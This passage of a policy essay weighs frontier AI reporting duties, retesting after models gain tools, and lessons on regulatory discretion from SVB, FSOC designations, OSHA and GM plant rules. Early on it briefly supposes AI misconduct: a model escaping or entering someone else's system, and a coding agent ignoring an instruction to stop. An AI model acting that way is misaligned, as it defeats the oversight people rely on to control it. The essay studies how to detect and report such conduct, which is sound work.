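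The recommendation sets no minimum level of harm, so the Medicare access would probably have to be reported even though the prime minister called it minor. But misaligned behaviour could also include a coding agent that ignores an instruction to stop, and a regulator with thousands of such reports might overlook one about an escape. The legislation will need to rank incidents by severity, perhaps by requiring immediate notice when a model enters someone else's system and a quarterly count of lesser failures.

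According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time should also get some protection from penalties, because this would make them less reluctant to look for problems. The review also recommended considering a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The government would have to prepare to receive the reports too, or an urgent message could again wait for days in a general inbox.

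None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no duty and gives no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in early 2027 but has not decided which developers it will cover.

### When a released model becomes more dangerous

A duty that applies only at release can also come too early. Suppose a developer releases a chatbot in January and in June lets it browse the web, run programs and control a user's computer. The weights haven't changed, but the model can now do things the January tests didn't measure.

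SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer's framework must explain how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so they may not publish a definition. In the chatbot example, a developer could argue that new tools don't create a new version because the model itself is the same.

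The European Commission, by contrast, treats a developer's later work on its own model as part of the same life cycle, and the developer must keep the documentation up to date throughout, according to PPC Land. The developer's duties therefore continue after release, and nobody has to decide whether an update amounts to a new model.

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Connecting a model to powerful tools uses no training compute, so it doesn't make a company the provider under this test, however much it adds to what the model can do.

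A better definition of substantial modification would depend on what the model can do. The developer could repeat a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests after each major change, including new tools, and publish a new report if a score rose by more than 5%. It would have to compare each score with the one in its last published report, not with the previous version's. Otherwise, ten updates that each raised the score by 4% would never trigger a report, although together they would raise it by

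1.04^10 − 1 ≈ 48%.

Repeated testing helps less with open-weight models because the developer can't recall released copies. Release is therefore the developer's last chance to prevent misuse, which is a strong reason to require thorough tests then, including tests of what the model can do after cheap modification. Australia's planned rules would require evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends.

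### Counting incidents by stage

The most direct evidence would be a count of serious incidents during training, testing and internal use, and after release. Investigators would record who was harmed in each incident, who noticed first and how long it took for the authorities to find out. The case for regulating earlier stages would be weak if nearly all the harm came from released models, and stronger if much of it came from testing, which duties that began at release would not cover.

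California's incident reports won't provide this count. The state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, but developers have to file it only for incidents that meet SB 53's narrow definition. A legislature would also need to require reports of less serious escapes, at least for a trial period.

Auditors could estimate how many incidents developers miss or conceal by searching the logs independently. Suppose a developer lists 80 incidents, and auditors find 30 in their own search, of which 20 are on the developer's list. The developer has then recorded two-thirds of the incidents that the auditors found. If it recorded the same share of all incidents, the total is about

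80 ÷ (20 ÷ 30) = 120,

so about 40 are missing from its list. The true total could be higher, because both searches are more likely to find conspicuous incidents than well-hidden ones.

A trial period would also show the drawbacks of early reporting. Researchers could compare how many dangerous-capability tests developers ran before and after the duty began, and check how long the reports took to write and whether defenders had to wait longer for new models. A sharp fall in testing would be a serious warning, though it could also mean that developers had cancelled tests they couldn't run safely.

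An independent laboratory could measure changes after release by retesting the same models 6 and 12 months later with the tools and modifications then available. If the scores for dangerous capabilities barely moved, one thorough assessment at release would be enough for most models. If a model's scores often rose past the level at which its developer had promised stronger safeguards, the law would need to require regular retesting for as long as a model remained in use.

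## Whether officials use discretion well: evidence from other fields

Regular retesting could show that a model had become more dangerous, but officials would still have to decide what to do. Designation, company-level supervision and public enforcement of a general duty of care all depend on officials judging well when to act. AI law is too new to show whether they do so. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and officials in California, New York and Illinois can't place an uncovered model under the frontier duties.

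Older fields of regulation offer a longer record than frontier AI does. US officials have had discretion over banks, other financial companies, workplaces and genetically modified plants, and in each field a fixed trigger or a specific rule has failed to cover some cases.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier AI with banking, so a bank failure is a fair test of company-level regulation. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets.

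After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter rules for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised that threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to groups with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this discretion to apply a weaker version of the rules to all groups in that range, with long transition periods. Silicon Valley Bank passed $100 billion in June 2021. It failed in 2023, a year before its first supervisory stress test was due.

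The strictest of the older rules applied to a group with $250 billion in assets *or* $10 billion of foreign exposure. SVB had passed the foreign exposure threshold by mid-2020, so the old rules would have covered it, although the Federal Reserve notes that the bank might have reduced its foreign business to stay below the threshold.

It is less clear that those rules would have saved the bank. One of them, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to meet 30 days of withdrawals under stress. In February 2023 SVB would have had 82.6% of the required amount, a shortfall of about $14 billion. The full requirement was therefore roughly

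14 ÷ 0.174 ≈ $80 billion.

On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Even $80 billion of liquid assets would not have covered both. The rule might still have helped by making the bank manage its money differently long before the run. The Federal Reserve concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made it more resilient (quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

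Supervisors could criticise the bank, downgrade its ratings and take enforcement action even without the old rules. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review describes the sequence of events.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings about SVB's management of liquidity |
| May 2022 | Supervisors tell SVB that its risk-management programme is not effective |
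| July 2022 | SVB starts failing its own liquidity stress tests |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade SVB for the first time since at least 2017 |
| November 2022 | Supervisors tell SVB that its interest-rate simulations are unreliable |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails before supervisors deliver an agreement requiring it to fix these problems |

Supervisors had spent more than seven months on that agreement. By the end, SVB had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had noticed much of what was wrong but had not made the bank fix it.

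Staffing explains part of the delay. About eight people supervised SVB until 2021, and scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020 while the bank grew rapidly. Across the Federal Reserve System, the number of supervisors fell by 3% from 2016 to 2022 while banking assets grew by 37%, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41%. But the SVB team was still slow after it grew to about 20 people in 2021.

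The review also describes supervisors who kept collecting evidence and looking for consensus. Staff in San Francisco had the authority to change many ratings but usually asked Washington first. The Federal Reserve also found that as SVB approached the $100 billion threshold, supervisors were wary of seeming to impose the tougher rules before the bank was big enough for them. An AI regulator could easily develop the same habit and leave a model alone because it falls just below a compute threshold, even where the law lets officials designate it.

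### Who was to blame for the delay

The 2023 review partly blamed the 2018 law and the Federal Reserve's changes under Randal Quarles, then its Vice Chair for Supervision. Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required this. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputed that explanation at the time and pointed instead to inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of financial conditions.

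A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, supports the sceptics' view. Michelle Bowman, the current Vice Chair for Supervision, announced its initial findings in September 2026. Supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). The firm attributed their inaction partly to unclear authority and a long-standing culture in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles caused the delay.

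Critics doubt that the second review is independent. In a letter to Bowman on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Democratic members of the committee argue that the firm appears to have deep connections to Quarles and note that Bowman voted for the deregulation. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the 2023 review as an internal review that staff wrote quickly and with a limited scope. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, reports that the preliminary findings reassess three earlier government reviews, so they add little new evidence.

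Both reviews found that supervisors were slow, but they disagree about why. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also identified several occasions when officials should have acted earlier or more strongly, Banking Dive reported. The reviews' explanations are compatible. A bank complains about an unnecessary order within days, but nobody may notice that a necessary one is missing until the bank fails. This already gave cautious staff a reason to wait, and signals from their superiors to demand more proof would have strengthened it.

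AI supervisors would start with some disadvantages compared with bank supervisors. SVB sent the Federal Reserve monthly liquidity data, and examiners could put a dollar figure on its losses, while nobody has a comparable measure of how close a model is to causing a catastrophe. The government also guaranteed SVB's deposits within days of the failure, but no official can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But an AI supervisor would have only five to ten leading companies to watch. It would still need enough staff, since the Federal Reserve assigned about 20 people to one bank and the EU's whole enforcement unit had 36.

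### Four designations and none left

The closest precedent for designating AI models is the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US financial regulators that the Treasury Secretary chairs. Rules for banks had not covered large companies such as AIG, the insurer that the government rescued in 2008, so Congress let the council place a non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if its "material financial distress" could threaten the country's financial stability.

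The Financial Stability Oversight Council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife between July 2013 and December 2014. Only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. In March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rescinded MetLife's designation. She found in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016) that the council had ignored or abandoned two of its own published definitions. An agency may change its interpretation of a law, but it has to explain why.

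The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress, according to Simpson Thacher's *MetLife Wins Court Ruling Removing FSOC's "Too-Big-to-Fail" Designation* (2016). The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company, which Courthouse News reports was the judge's other ground for removing the designation.

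Some invented figures show why both omissions matter. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $100 billion, and the chance of failure is 1 in 2,000 a year. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If designation halved the chance of failure, it would prevent an expected $25 million in losses a year, so it would do more harm than good if it cost $40 million a year. A council can't make this comparison if it assumes the company will fail and ignores the cost of designation.

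The other designations ended without a court order. The council released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company had cut its assets by more than half, and AIG in 2017. The government dropped its appeal against the MetLife judgment in January 2018. The council released Prudential that October, which left no non-bank company under this kind of supervision. In 2019 the council changed its guidance to favour rules for risky activities over designating individual companies, and to require an analysis of costs and the likelihood of distress before any designation. It reversed those changes in 2023. It does not appear to have designated another non-bank company since MetLife.

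Officials did use this power, and GE Capital's case is the best argument for it. Designation gave the company a reason to become less risky and a way to end the designation once it had, although its parent also had business reasons for shrinking it. The later history is less encouraging about designation as a stable safeguard, because the standard for using the power changed twice in four years even though Congress had not changed the power itself.

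The MetLife judgment also creates an awkward incentive for agencies to publish little about their criteria. The council lost partly because it departed from its own published definitions, and a court has less to hold against an agency that has published little. If the Commission announced a benchmark score for designation, a developer below that score could cite it in court. That would make designation more predictable, but it may give officials a reason to prefer the unweighted list in Annex XIII. A legislature could remove the choice by requiring the agency to publish its criteria.

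The comparison fails in two ways. MetLife was a famous company with public accounts, so the council did not have to find it, whereas the hardest AI cases involve developers that officials may not have heard of. Insurers also change slowly. The court took about 15 months to decide whether MetLife's designation was lawful. An AI developer could release several new models in that time, and a dispute about a designation might end long after people had stopped using the model.

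### A general duty at work

US employers have long had a general duty of care. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires them to follow specific standards, such as limits on exposure to particular chemicals. Its general duty clause also requires them to keep workplaces free of known hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) uses the clause where no standard applies, and *OSHA's Proposed General Duty Clause Modifications*, by the law firm Ogletree Deakins, calls it a "catch-all".

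To enforce the clause, OSHA must prove four things:

- a condition at the workplace exposed workers to a hazard;
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
- the hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible precaution would have removed or substantially reduced it.

Accidents often bring cases to OSHA's attention, though it can act before anyone is injured. In February 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed the trainer Dawn Brancheau. No standard covered working with killer whales, so OSHA cited the company under the general duty clause that August, just before the law's six-month deadline for citations. OSHA wanted trainers to stay behind barriers or at a safe distance during shows.

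SeaWorld argued that its training and precautions had made the work safe enough. In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the citation by two votes to one. The majority treated the company's own safety measures and incident records as evidence that it recognised the danger. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the same reasoning would let OSHA regulate tackling in American football.

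A frontier developer's safety framework could serve as similar evidence. If the framework lists help with virus design as a hazard, the developer can hardly claim that it didn't recognise that hazard. Companies might respond by writing less down or running fewer tests. But the clause also covers hazards that the *industry* recognises, so a developer that avoided testing for a well-known hazard would still have the duty.

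OSHA has had more trouble with heat cases. In August 2012 a temporary worker collapsed on a roof in Ohio when the temperature was in the low 80s Fahrenheit, about 28°C, and later died. OSHA cited his employer, A.H. Sturgill Roofing. In 2019 the independent commission that reviews citations threw out the case, again by two votes to one, because OSHA had not proved that the heat that day was excessive or that its proposed precautions would have been feasible and effective.

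Because the general duty clause was hard to enforce, OSHA proposed fixed triggers. In August 2024, it proposed a heat standard that would require water and rest areas when the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reaches 80°F. At 90°F, workers would also get a 15-minute paid break every two hours. An inspector could then check the heat index and the break schedule instead of arguing about whether the heat was dangerous. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same move from principles to rules for AI, but OSHA had relied on the general duty clause for decades before it proposed the standard.

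In July 2025 OSHA also proposed to narrow the clause. According to Morgan Lewis' *OSHA's Aggressive Deregulatory Efforts Begin* (2025), employers would not have to remove a hazard if the risky activity is integral to a professional or performance-based occupation and they could remove it only by "fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity". According to Ogletree Deakins, OSHA had in mind sectors such as sport and live entertainment and estimated the savings at about $514,000 a year. That equals the maximum 2025 fines for about 31 serious violations, so OSHA evidently expected the change to affect few cases.

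The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, opposes the change because the clause protects people from preventable dangers that no standard covers. Ogletree Deakins thinks critics have misunderstood how narrow the proposal is, while Morgan Lewis thinks OSHA's reasoning could extend to any job with inherent risks. OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) was still a proposed rule in a compliance service's July 2026 copy.

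A similar exclusion in AI law could remove the duty where it matters most. The company in Case B, which makes a specialised biology model, would argue that designing viruses is the model's essential function and that removing the danger would destroy the product. It would have a weaker argument against vetting users, because vetting would not change how the model works.

The workplace record is the most favourable of the four to official discretion, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. OSHA knows where most large employers are, and workers who see a hazard can complain, but the people at risk from a biology model don't know that it exists. Enforcing the clause can also take years. An employer that contests a citation in good faith need not fix the hazard until the review commission finishes the case, and more than four years passed between Brancheau's death and the appeals court's decision.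 An AI law would need a way to impose urgent precautions while a developer appeals. The requirement that someone recognised the hazard would also exclude dangers that are new to everyone, and covering those dangers is a common reason for wanting a general duty in AI.

### Genetically modified plants

The US record on genetically modified plants is a test of setting a fixed trigger and revising it later. From 1987, the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) required permission to grow or move a modified plant if its developer had used material from a plant pest. The rule covered most modified plants at the time, because scientists commonly used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours, to carry new genes into them.

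The trigger depended on how developers made a plant rather than on what the plant might do. They later learned to shoot genes into cells on tiny metal particles, or to edit a plant's existing DNA, without using any pest material. In 2011 APHIS confirmed that its rules did not cover a weedkiller-resistant Kentucky bluegrass that the lawn-care company Scotts had made with a particle gun. Scotts would have needed permission if it had used *Agrobacterium* to put the same gene into the same grass. In 2016 APHIS confirmed that its rules did not cover a gene-edited mushroom that resists browning either.

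APHIS could also regulate noxious weeds, whatever technique produced them, but it declined to use that power for the bluegrass. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal district judge vacates key provisions*, the agency has kept the two systems separate, so it doesn't treat a modified plant as a noxious weed unless the unmodified plant is already one. APHIS had discretion over cases that its trigger missed, but its own approach made it almost useless for a plant whose danger came from the modification.

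APHIS took 16 years to update the trigger. It announced in 2004 that it intended to revise the rules, published a proposal in 2008 and adopted a final rule in May 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). The new rule depended more on a plant's traits, and exempted some plants with changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Developers could decide for themselves whether an exemption applied, though Hogan Lovells notes that they routinely asked APHIS to confirm it. Buyers and investors presumably found an official letter more reassuring than the developer's own opinion, and the same might be true when AI developers classify their own models.

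Bloomberg Law's *Genetically Engineered Organism Rule Gets Struck Down by Court* (2024) reported that on 2 December 2024 the court struck down the rule as arbitrary and capricious. The farming and environmental groups that brought the case had argued that the rule effectively abandoned federal oversight. The ruling applied only to the future, and APHIS (2024) told developers that its earlier decisions and permits remained valid. Later that month APHIS returned to the rules in force before 2020, restoring the trigger it had set out to replace twenty years earlier. Those rules include a procedure called "Am I Regulated", in which a developer asks whether the trigger covers its product.

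Supporters of fixed triggers in AI law rely on someone to revise them when they stop working. This record gives serious reason to worry that a revision may take longer than the technology takes to change, and that a court may then overturn it. The regular review that ARI proposes would reduce the risk of delay, and a careful public explanation of each change would reduce the risk of a court overturning it.

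But the plant trigger was much worse than a compute threshold. The use of pest material to modify a plant has almost no bearing on whether the plant is harmful, whereas training compute does tend to rise with capability. The bluegrass and the mushroom show that a trigger can go out of date, but not that the gap caused serious harm, since many modified plants pose little risk. Plants also take seasons to breed and test, so APHIS could leave its rules unchanged for years at less risk than an AI regulator could.

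### What went with officials acting

Four records are too few to separate one cause from another, and other fields might give different results. But they allow a rough comparison of the conditions under which officials acted.

| Record | How officials used discretion | Staff and information | Deadline for acting | Effect of review by courts or tribunals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Late | Too few staff until 2021, but extensive information | None for stronger enforcement | Little direct effect |
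| Non-bank financial companies | Four designations, all since ended | Expert agencies and detailed company accounts | None for choosing a company | Ended MetLife's designation |
| General duty at work | Regularly, with mixed success | Complaints and accident reports | Six months to issue a citation | Upheld the SeaWorld case, rejected the roofing case |
| Modified plants | Declined for the bluegrass | Developers asked about their own products | None for revising the trigger | Struck down the revised rule |

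More staff and better information probably help, but the SVB case shows they aren't enough. By 2022 the bank's supervisors had a larger team and a long list of its faults, but they had no deadline for acting and no clear understanding of who could decide without asking someone else.

Deadlines look more promising. OSHA cited SeaWorld within six months because it would otherwise have lost the right to do so, while Federal Reserve staff spent more than six months on an agreement they never delivered. The Federal Reserve has since moved towards firmer escalation by requiring supervisors to report unresolved concerns to senior officials every month, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that Bowman described a wider restructuring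 in testimony published on 30 November.

The AI Act has no equivalent deadline for the Commission once its scientific panel has sent an alert. A legislature could require a decision within 60 days, with published reasons either way. Seven months would be too long. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the leading models by four to eight months, so a similar open-weight model might well have appeared by then. If the deadline is very short, officials may run out of time and refuse to designate a model simply because the evidence is incomplete. They could avoid this with a temporary designation that lapses unless they confirm it.

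Judicial review protects companies from decisions that officials can't explain, as in the MetLife case. But, as under the AI Act, it does much less when an official fails to act. The plant case is a partial exception, because outside groups persuaded a court that an agency had loosened its rules too far. However, those groups could challenge a published rule, whereas an official who quietly ignores one model leaves nothing similar to contest.

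### Testing AI regulators directly

The most important evidence would come from comparing what an AI regulator did with what it could have done. Each regulator would keep a dated record of every uncovered model reported to it, including those it decided to leave alone. An independent laboratory would test a sample of models below the compute threshold against the published criteria, without knowing the regulator's decisions.

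Suppose that over two years the laboratory found 20 models that met the criteria, and the Commission designated nine of them, along with three others that the laboratory considered harmless. The Commission would have caught 45% of the models it should have, and a quarter of its designations would have been mistakes. Fixed triggers alone would have caught none of the 20, but would have burdened nobody by mistake. Lowering the threshold might have caught all 20 along with 150 harmless models. Discretion would have performed fairly well unless the designations came too late to change anything. The record should therefore also show the number of days from the first warning to the decision, and from the decision to any new safeguard.

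The same record could reveal favouritism, but with 12 designations in two years, a statistical test would detect only the most blatant bias against foreign developers. Researchers would learn more by finding pairs of models with nearly equal scores that the regulator treated differently, then reading its reasons. If the regulator could give no reasons, or gave reasons it had ignored in other cases, that would support the case for using fixed triggers alone.

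Comparing places with different powers would also help. The Commission can designate a model like the one in Case A, but California can't. If the developer of such a model tested it more thoroughly in the months after a European designation, and developers of similar undesignated models did not, the designation was probably the reason. Researchers would have to check that the developer had not already planned the tests, for example to satisfy a large customer.
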